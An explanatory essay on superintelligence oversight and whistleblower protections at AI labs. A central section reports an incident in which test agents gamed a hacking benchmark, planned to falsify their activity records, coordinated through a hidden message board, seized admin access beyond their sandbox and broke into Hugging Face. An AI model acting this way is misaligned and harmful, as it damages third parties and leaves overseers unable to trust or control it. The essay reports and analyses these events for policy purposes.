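# Government oversight and arms control for superintelligence, and the role of whistleblowers inside AI labs

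## What the policies are meant to prevent, and why insiders matter

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and during 2026 it became a live legal question whether governments should let them, and on what terms. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, published essays within hours of each other calling for limits on the technology they sell. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, public concern and sweeping Democratic victories in that month's midterm elections had by then made the US Congress more likely to pass a safety law.

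The policies concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training, a process in which computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs score well on examples and tasks. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and lawmakers have based rules on that amount because it can be counted before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models has one at 10^26. Reaching the larger number would take about 29 days on a hundred thousand chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which few companies can afford.

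Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, before or without public release. It matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. A company would do this on its own computers, with models that no customer had used.

### Two dangers

One danger is that people lose control of AI systems. Training rewards whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developer wanted, so a model can learn to act in ways its makers never asked for. For now, developers rely on people to notice and correct this. That gets harder as models overtake their overseers, who can no longer tell a good result from a trick, and it becomes impossible if a model can also evade attempts to shut it down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president,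 Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system (one that pursues exactly the aims its makers intended) might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, though they don't specify how far.

The other danger is that one company or one state gains decisive power over everyone else. Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But if a company's AI did research ten times as fast as humans do, a three-month lead would yield two and a half years of progress at the human pace, and the company could use those gains in the next round of research before anyone caught up. The factor of ten is illustrative and the real one might be much smaller, but any large speed-up would turn a modest lead into a big one. Amodei has the same worry about countries, and he rejects a halt to development partly because, as Common Dreams quoted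 him, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Most of the difficulty in this field arises because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. For example, a country that stops its own developers for safety may lose the lead to a country that doesn't, and a government that takes over the developers to restrain them ends up holding the power itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

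In July 2026, OpenAI had a small failure of control while testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to break into a program with a known weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI ran the models as agents, with each copy working through many steps on its own using tools such as a command line. It had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products to see the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and was supposed to get software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that all the agents shared.

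Three outside researchers later reconstructed what happened. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that were impossible because the weakness they had to use didn't allow a break-in. Agents on those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They came across traces of other agents in Artifactory, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board there by creating folders whose names were the messages. More than fifty agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, posting over 70,000 messages and files.

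Early on, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have produced the right answer without breaking into anything. But they acted as if the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag that was obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to hide the cheat, including ways to falsify their activity records.

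The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that stealing solutions, the motive given in early press accounts such as The Decoder's, was secondary. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents uploaded rigged datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data and then run the agents' commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI counted 41 server processes on which the agents ran code, and reported that they went from the first of these to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

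This incident is limited evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test and OpenAI was able to shut them down. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems want power, but better evidence for the narrower claim that a large group of agents can organise itself around a goal nobody set and do serious damage to a third party without the people in charge knowing.

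There are also reasons for some caution about the numbers. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the seven questions. Six closely resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators stated that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so many records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable.

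### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had told law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI's own account shows that its staff had known some of what had happened for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
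| 26 May | Agents in training got onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this date |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed; responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders, though their leaders did not know of the message board |
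| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing the source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face went public | The public and law enforcement, still without the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone |

Eight weeks passed between 26 May and 21 July. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Testing resumed on 7 July, two days after the responders found the compromised Artifactory, and the new message board appeared the next day. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, according to The New York Times, as relayed by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

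What strikes me as odd to leave out of most retellings is how far down in the company the knowledge sat.

Staff on call on 27 June saw agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on 6 July. If a regulator had asked about it that week, OpenAI's management might have unknowingly given a false answer.

Outsiders can discover some incidents on their own. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He could find this evidence because the agents had acted on a public website. Outsiders had far less to find when agents took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July.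 The public knows the details of that incident because OpenAI published them.

This is the information gap between developers and governments. A developer knows which models it has, what they did in testing and which employees objected, while a government knows only what the developer publishes, what the law compels it to hand over and what somebody tells it. The usual triggers for oversight would not have closed the gap in this case. The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that begins at release would have missed it. A compute threshold would not have distinguished it from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, because OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The prototype differed from Sol in its training, which had aimed at persistence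 and at teamwork between agents.

By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had announced the attack, and its investigation had turned up OpenAI's server name. Defenders of voluntary openness can fairly point out that OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of the alert that started OpenAI's own investigation, went public the day after, and let critics read its records. But The Straits Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, and nobody can say what it would have disclosed if the agents had never left its own network. OpenAI is not a special case, since METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

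That leaves the people who work there, and they can put themselves at risk by talking. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute.

### Four answers

Proposals for dealing with the two dangers fall into four broad groups.

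- Companies police themselves under voluntary commitments, an approach close to that of Altman and Brockman, who want developers to agree on common standards.
- Law requires checks and a slower pace, as Amodei proposes, with a government that can block a dangerous model.
- Law and treaty ban superintelligence: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill for a permanent ban in the United States, and a treaty would have to extend it to other countries.
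- States deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, an idea that the researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out in 2025.

Altman and Amodei both want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass a capability threshold, but they disagree about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules, while Amodei would put the decision in law. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough in either case.

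All four policies need facts from inside the developers. A company can't hold a rival to a shared standard, and a state can't deter a project, without some idea of what the other side is building. So the process begins with an employee who has seen something like the agents' messages in May and must decide whom to tell. If the employee's report gets outside the company, the public and officials may or may not respond. A government that takes it seriously needs the power to inspect the developer and, if necessary, stop it. Stopping a developer in one country doesn't restrain developers in others, so states then have to agree on limits, check that other states keep them, and decide how to respond to a state that cheats.

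## What an insider can report, and to whom

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A worker at a frontier developer could report a breach of law, a breach of the company's own safety rules, a danger that breaks no rule, or a forecast about where the company is heading. Each kind of report needs different evidence, and different people can act on it.

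### Four kinds of information

Reports of lawbreaking are the simplest to handle. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it has finished a safety test it never ran. The worker needs the false statement and something that contradicts it, such as a log with no record of the test. A regulator, prosecutor or court can act on that evidence without deciding how dangerous the model is.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models and for what it will do when a model reaches a danger level. A manager would breach it, for example, by giving the whole staff access to a model before the required tests. The framework's text and a dated access record would prove the breach. But the framework is the company's own promise, so mostly its executives and directors can act on a breach, and a government can enforce it only where a law makes it binding. The government might not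 even hear of the problem. Google DeepMind stated only that it aims to inform the authorities when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, in its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The institute is still urging OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities at all.

Some dangers don't violate any law or company policy. Two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, and the press report of their warning mentions no law or policy that the monitoring violated. Ben Gantt, a law student at Harvard, gives the example of a model that draws users into emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. To report such a danger, a worker needs technical evidence, such as what the model did or which safeguard is missing, and an argument that connects the evidence to a likely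 harm. Someone with expertise then has to judge the argument. Management can fix the problem the same day, but a government needs either a general power over dangerous models or a new law.

A forecast is harder still to prove. An employee might conclude from research plans that the company will hand most of its research to AI systems within a year, before it has a reliable way to check their work. The employee's warning is more useful if it separates the facts others can check (the plan, the date, the number of people assigned to checking) from the prediction, since colleagues may draw a different conclusion from the same facts. No regulator can penalise a company for what somebody thinks it will do, so the audience is legislators, voters, investors and other staff. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees addressed that audience in an open letter accusing the company of "recklessly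 racing" to build AI with general human-level ability.

Most early warnings about superintelligence will probably be forecasts or reports of dangers that break no rule, because few laws yet deal with recursive self-improvement. Gantt points out that older whistleblower protections generally cover only reports of law-breaking, so they may not protect the people who give these warnings.

### The routes, from a manager to the public

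Recipients further from the company are more independent of it, but reporting to them gives the worker less control over who reads the details. Leaked security details, such as which test runs nobody watches, can show an attacker where to strike. Leaked trade secrets, such as training methods, help a rival company or a hostile state catch up, which makes the race worse. A worker can often describe the danger without revealing either, for example by reporting that certain runs went unmonitored without explaining how the monitors work or how to reach the machines.

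The worker's manager knows the context and may be able to stop a run within minutes, and reporting to the manager keeps secrets inside the company. For roughly this reason, OpenAI (2026) tells staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January, that normal business channels are often best for AI safety concerns. But the manager may be the person responsible for meeting the deadline, and will know from the start who raised the concern. OpenAI's definition of retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm to a worker because of a report) excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a worker who gets a bad review after complaining may have trouble showing that the complaint caused it. A concern can also go no further than its first recipient, as happened with the alert about OpenAI's agents on 27 June.

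An anonymous internal channel also keeps secrets inside the company, and it hides the worker's name. OpenAI has had one since April 2024 and says it can reply without learning who made the report. Anonymity offers little protection when few people know the reported fact. If only five people knew about a skipped test, the company would have a one-in-five chance of guessing who reported it, even before anyone looked at metadata.

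It remains unclear how risky internal reporting is. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), people who first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 and 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If a group of 1,000 whistleblowers matched both figures and 100 of them suffered retaliation, it would affect 95 of the 750 who first reported internally (about 13%), compared with 5 of the other 250 (2%).

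The true gap is probably less than sixfold. The two figures describe different groups of people, and those punished for reporting internally have an extra reason to go to the SEC, which puts them in the data. Some gap is still plausible, since an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act for the company. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to outside experts without revealing confidential information.

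A board or its safety committee can overrule the chief executive, which no manager or compliance officer can do, but workers can have trouble reaching it. At OpenAI, the compliance team reviews each safety concern and decides whether to pass it to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy gives a worker who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct path to that committee. A worker who bypasses the executives anyway may still have to work for them afterward.

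A regulator can demand documents and, where the law allows, impose penalties. OpenAI's policy lets workers go to outside authorities without telling the company first, and gives the California attorney general's hotline as an example. A regulator's staff usually have a duty to keep secrets, but secrets can still leak from a government's computers. I expect a more common problem is that a report reaches an agency with no power over the danger it describes.

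Legislators don't have that limit because they can change the rules, which makes them a natural audience for forecasts. But a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel an answer. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), he told OpenAI on 2 September that its response was insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs. The worker also takes a political risk, since a member may want to use the story in public, and a congressional office is worse than a regulator at keeping technical secrets.

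Journalists can reach the whole public at once and keep a source's name out of print. Their reporting can also prompt legislators to act. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes how five senators questioned the company in 2024 after The Washington Post reported employees' warnings about rushed safety tests. But going to the press carries the greatest legal risk for the worker, and nobody can take back a secret once a newspaper has printed it.

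Workers should be careful about company assurances of protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects companies' answers to a questionnaire, including whether they protect staff who turn to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer "full", but its note mentioned only government agencies, and its January 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Contact with outside safety groups is also risky. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had found the three safety researchers' private chats with an outside researcher before it dismissed them.

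Public resignation suits a forecast best, because the worker can explain their judgement without revealing any secret, and giving up a well-paid job is evidence of sincerity (though not of being right). Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that objections and resignations work partly because companies fear that staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also thinks events often move too fast to wait for legislation. But a worker who resigns loses their income and access, and the company loses someone who might have objected next time.

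### What the companies publish

Most developers don't publish the rules of their internal whistleblowing channels. The table shows where each company stood on publishing them, according to AIWI in January 2026, and the grade the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it for governance and accountability in July. The grade also reflects how the company is set up, so it doesn't measure whistleblowing alone.

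| Company | Whistleblowing policy it has published | Notable feature | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only the part on breaches of its safety framework | Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework | B |
| OpenAI | The full policy, 13 pages | A separate process for AI safety concerns | C |
| Google DeepMind | None, apart from Google's general code of conduct | Told the institute in 2025 that it gives reporters an outcome within 90 days | C- |
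| Meta | None | Reviewers thought the policy reasonable, but undermined by enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement | D+ |
| xAI | None | Told the institute in 2025 that its policy covers only breaches of law | F |

xAI's answer means that three of the four kinds of information fall outside its policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the institute that theirs cover breaches of the safety framework, dangers that break no specific policy, pressure to lower safety standards, and misleading statements about what the AI can do. OpenAI claimed all of these except misleading statements. In the 2026 round xAI didn't answer at all.

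OpenAI's policy is the most complete that outsiders can examine. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the previous version, and found that the new one wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI also welcomed the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. But those deadlines appear in the part of the policy on misconduct. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended. It says the review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation.

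Anthropic's published policy is narrower but clearer about who is responsible. Reports go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer, and both are executives. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its reporting channel works.

There is very little data on whether employees know about these channels or trust them. On the page for its campaign to get the policies published, AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, but it gives no sample size. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. He gives no number either, and employees can have that worry without distrusting a hotline. The Future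 of Life Institute sent its questionnaire to companies rather than workers, and only four companies answered the whistleblowing questions in 2025. Companies could supply better evidence by publishing how many reports they get and what share are anonymous. A high share would suggest that staff don't feel safe giving their names.

### The monitoring warnings at OpenAI

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring did so internally, in emails to top executives. They worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests of their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the New York Times report, adds that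 other workers had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

Times reporters saw the messages, so the account of the exchange doesn't depend on the employees' memory. Some support also comes from outside the company. Researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems, and they said its first reaction was hostile. An OpenAI executive later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

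OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the published report, he does not dispute the emails or explain the executives' reply.

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the matter on 29 October. They cited the Times, so the letter doesn't independently confirm the story, but they added that OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned the warnings. That earlier letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI*, had asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it didn't monitor by default. A company could answer that question truthfully without mentioning that its own staff had complained about monitoring, and lawmakers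 who didn't suspect such complaints wouldn't know to ask about them.

Better monitoring might have helped. In late October OpenAI reported that when it replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the employees were right about something important. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood, and the alert of 27 June shows that an alarm achieves little if the person who receives it lets the run continue. We also judge the employees' warnings in hindsight, and the news mostly covers warnings that come true.

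OpenAI's policy might not have changed the outcome. It lists weaknesses in monitoring as an example of an AI safety concern, so it clearly covered the subject. But if the compliance team had asked whether the right people were making the decision with enough information, the team could have concluded that they were, since top executives had read the warning and decided to go ahead. The employees needed someone with the power to delay a test and no stake in the release date.

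### How contract terms keep people quiet

If an internal warning fails, a worker who reports the problem outside the company can face dismissal and a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality clause in their contract. These clauses forbid sharing the company's non-public information, and companies have good reason to want them because rivals could use their methods. But the clauses are often broad enough to cover failed safety tests as well as training methods, and a worker without a lawyer may not know which exceptions apply.

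A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is true and contains no secrets. It therefore covers forecasts and judgements that a confidentiality clause would not.

Equity terms can add a financial penalty to both. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which can become worth far more than their salaries, and a company can let staff keep this equity only if they sign or obey the other clauses. OpenAI initially set such a condition for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 with equity worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt. If someone in that position thinks speaking out carries a 20% chance of losing it all, the expected loss is $340,000 before any legal fees, while nearly all the benefit of the warning goes to other people. Even if the company would never enforce the clause, or a court would refuse to uphold it, the clause can deter a worker who isn't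 sure of that.

Contracts can also take away the reward for reporting. US law offers some whistleblowers a payment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI workers told the SEC that their agreements had made them waive it.

The companies now describe milder terms. In the 2025 questionnaire, Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI said theirs restrict only public disclosure and leave workers free to report internally or to regulators, and OpenAI added that it uses non-disparagement terms only where both sides agree to them. These are the companies' own accounts. An exception for regulators is a real improvement for workers who have seen a breach of law, but it helps much less when no regulator has the power to address their concern. AI company employees proposed a remedy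 in a 2024 open letter, described in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Companies would let staff voice risk-related concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and would not punish them for sharing confidential information about risks once other methods of reporting had failed.

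## The law that protects a person who reports

A private employer in the United States can usually dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. A worker who wants to report a danger safely therefore needs a law that covers the worker, the subject of the report and the person who receives it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, describes the existing laws as a patchwork. Congress has passed separate protections for railway staff, food workers and several other groups, but none specifically for people at AI companies. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, though even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether a court would apply this rule to a particular report.

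### State laws

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the most important statute is Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law. The employee can report to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. An employee with reasonable cause to suspect a violation is protected even if honestly mistaken about the law. If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue for lost pay and other damages, generally within three years, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

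Section 1102.5 doesn't protect a worker who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model's safeguards are easy to bypass, and that the model can then give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, the section doesn't protect the tester for reporting it.

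California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself and reports of a "catastrophic risk", according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

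- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list would not cover an employee who found that a model gave excellent advice on bombing a crowd with conventional explosives, however many people the advice endangered. LawAI used that example to criticize an earlier draft of the bill, and the criticism still applies to the final text.

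SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Members of a safety team qualify, but an engineer who trains models and sees evidence of such a risk probably doesn't. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If their employer retaliates, they can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order to stop it. SB 53 sets no filing deadline, so California's general three-year limit probably applies.

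Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. AIWI found that OpenAI staff have no direct path to the board's safety committee. The quarterly summaries would get some of their warnings to directors, although the company still writes those summaries.

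New York and Illinois protect reports of danger through general employment law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report it to a supervisor or a public body, but usually have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body. They have two years to sue for reinstatement, lost pay and, in some cases, punitive damages. The state's RAISE Act will impose safety duties on frontier developers from January 2027, and workers will be able to report a breach of those duties under Section 740 like any other violation of law.

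Illinois has a similar danger test for employees who report in good faith to a government agency or a superior, and its remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Illinois is therefore, like New York, an exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of violations, though *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names only New York. Neither state's law offers much protection to someone who works in San Francisco.

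### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 makes member states protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, job applicants and the staff of a company's suppliers. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months (six in justified cases). An employer that then punishes the worker has to prove that it acted for some other reason. National law sets the remedies and the deadline for suing.

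The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most general AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, about eight months before the legal protection began. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the office ask follow-up questions. Someone in California can also use it to reach a regulator with expertise and legal powers. But their job would still depend on American law, and they can't count on a European court to undo a dismissal by an American employer.

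The directive has the same basic limit as Section 1102.5. It protects reports of breaches, including likely future breaches and acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, but it offers no general protection for reports of dangerous conduct that EU law permits.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create one rule for the whole United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in the Senate as S.1792 on 15 May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the sponsors' main complaint was that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from telling the federal government what they know.

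The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, who need only a reasonable belief in what they report. It covers three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let outsiders, such as a foreign state, steal the company's technology.

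A worker could tell the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a person inside the company with authority over the worker or the power to investigate.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could then go to federal court. They would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that an employer couldn't use a contract to waive these rights or to force the dispute into arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case.

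A worker can file a claim within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the key facts, whichever is later, but never more than ten years after the retaliation. If a company dismissed an engineer in January 2027 for a reason that sounded innocent, the engineer could normally file until January 2033. If the engineer found an email in January 2032 that revealed the real reason, the deadline would move to January 2035. If the engineer found the email in January 2036 instead, the ten-year cap would make the deadline January 2037.

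The most detailed critique comes from supporters of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose twelve amendments on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They object mainly to the wording about failing to respond appropriately, which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. A worker would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly, and the employer could defend itself by pointing to any response at all. OpenAI's executives, for example, responded to the warnings about monitoring by saying that testing had to move fast, and a court might spend years deciding whether that response was appropriate. AIWI and CARMA would delete the phrase, which would leave the danger test that federal employees have had for decades.

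Another amendment would protect outside evaluators. Developers give some independent organisations access to unreleased models for testing, often under an unpaid partnership. Their staff might discover that a developer had hidden a bad result, but the bill doesn't cover them because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. AIWI and CARMA would cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court extended protection similarly in 2014, when it ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that a law against fraud at public companies also protects the employees of those companies' contractors.

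Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because courts haven't settled whether unvested equity (shares the worker hasn't yet earned the right to keep) counts as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median annual pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who lost a year of that pay, half of it equity, would receive about $557,000 if the court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted the equity. AIWI and CARMA want the bill to include unvested equity explicitly.

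Several of the proposals would help a worker before the case ends. A court could order the company to keep the worker in their job during the case. Workers on visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, so the government could grant them permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The law would also presume retaliation if the company punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already does, though the company could rebut that presumption. And it would forbid contracts that discourage reporting, even if the company never tried to enforce them.

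AIWI and CARMA would also protect workers who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Under their proposal, the Labor Department could fine a company for retaliation, up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who knowingly retaliated could face up to a year in prison, or five years if the report concerned a substantial and specific danger. The fine would probably deter more retaliation than the threat of prison, since it's hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a manager was thinking when they dismissed someone.

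### What happened in Congress

The Senate sent the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups then wrote to the committee's chairman in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* describes how one senator blocked a different bill this way after the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3. Grassley's attempt also failed, and his bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which doesn't identify an objector or a reason.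 The objection may have come from Grassley's own party, since *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and his may have been one of them.

The other route is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it, and Sayidali and colleagues judged this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add limits on chip exports to China, not whistleblower protections. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats, several of whom sponsored the bill, will then control both chambers, but Grassley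 will lose his chairmanship.

### Two people who learn the same fact

Suppose a developer switches off monitoring while it tests a new model's ability to attack software. No law requires the monitoring, and the company never promised it in its safety framework. Two people find out and reasonably believe that the tests endanger the public. One is a staff researcher who works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The other is an evaluator hired as an independent contractor.

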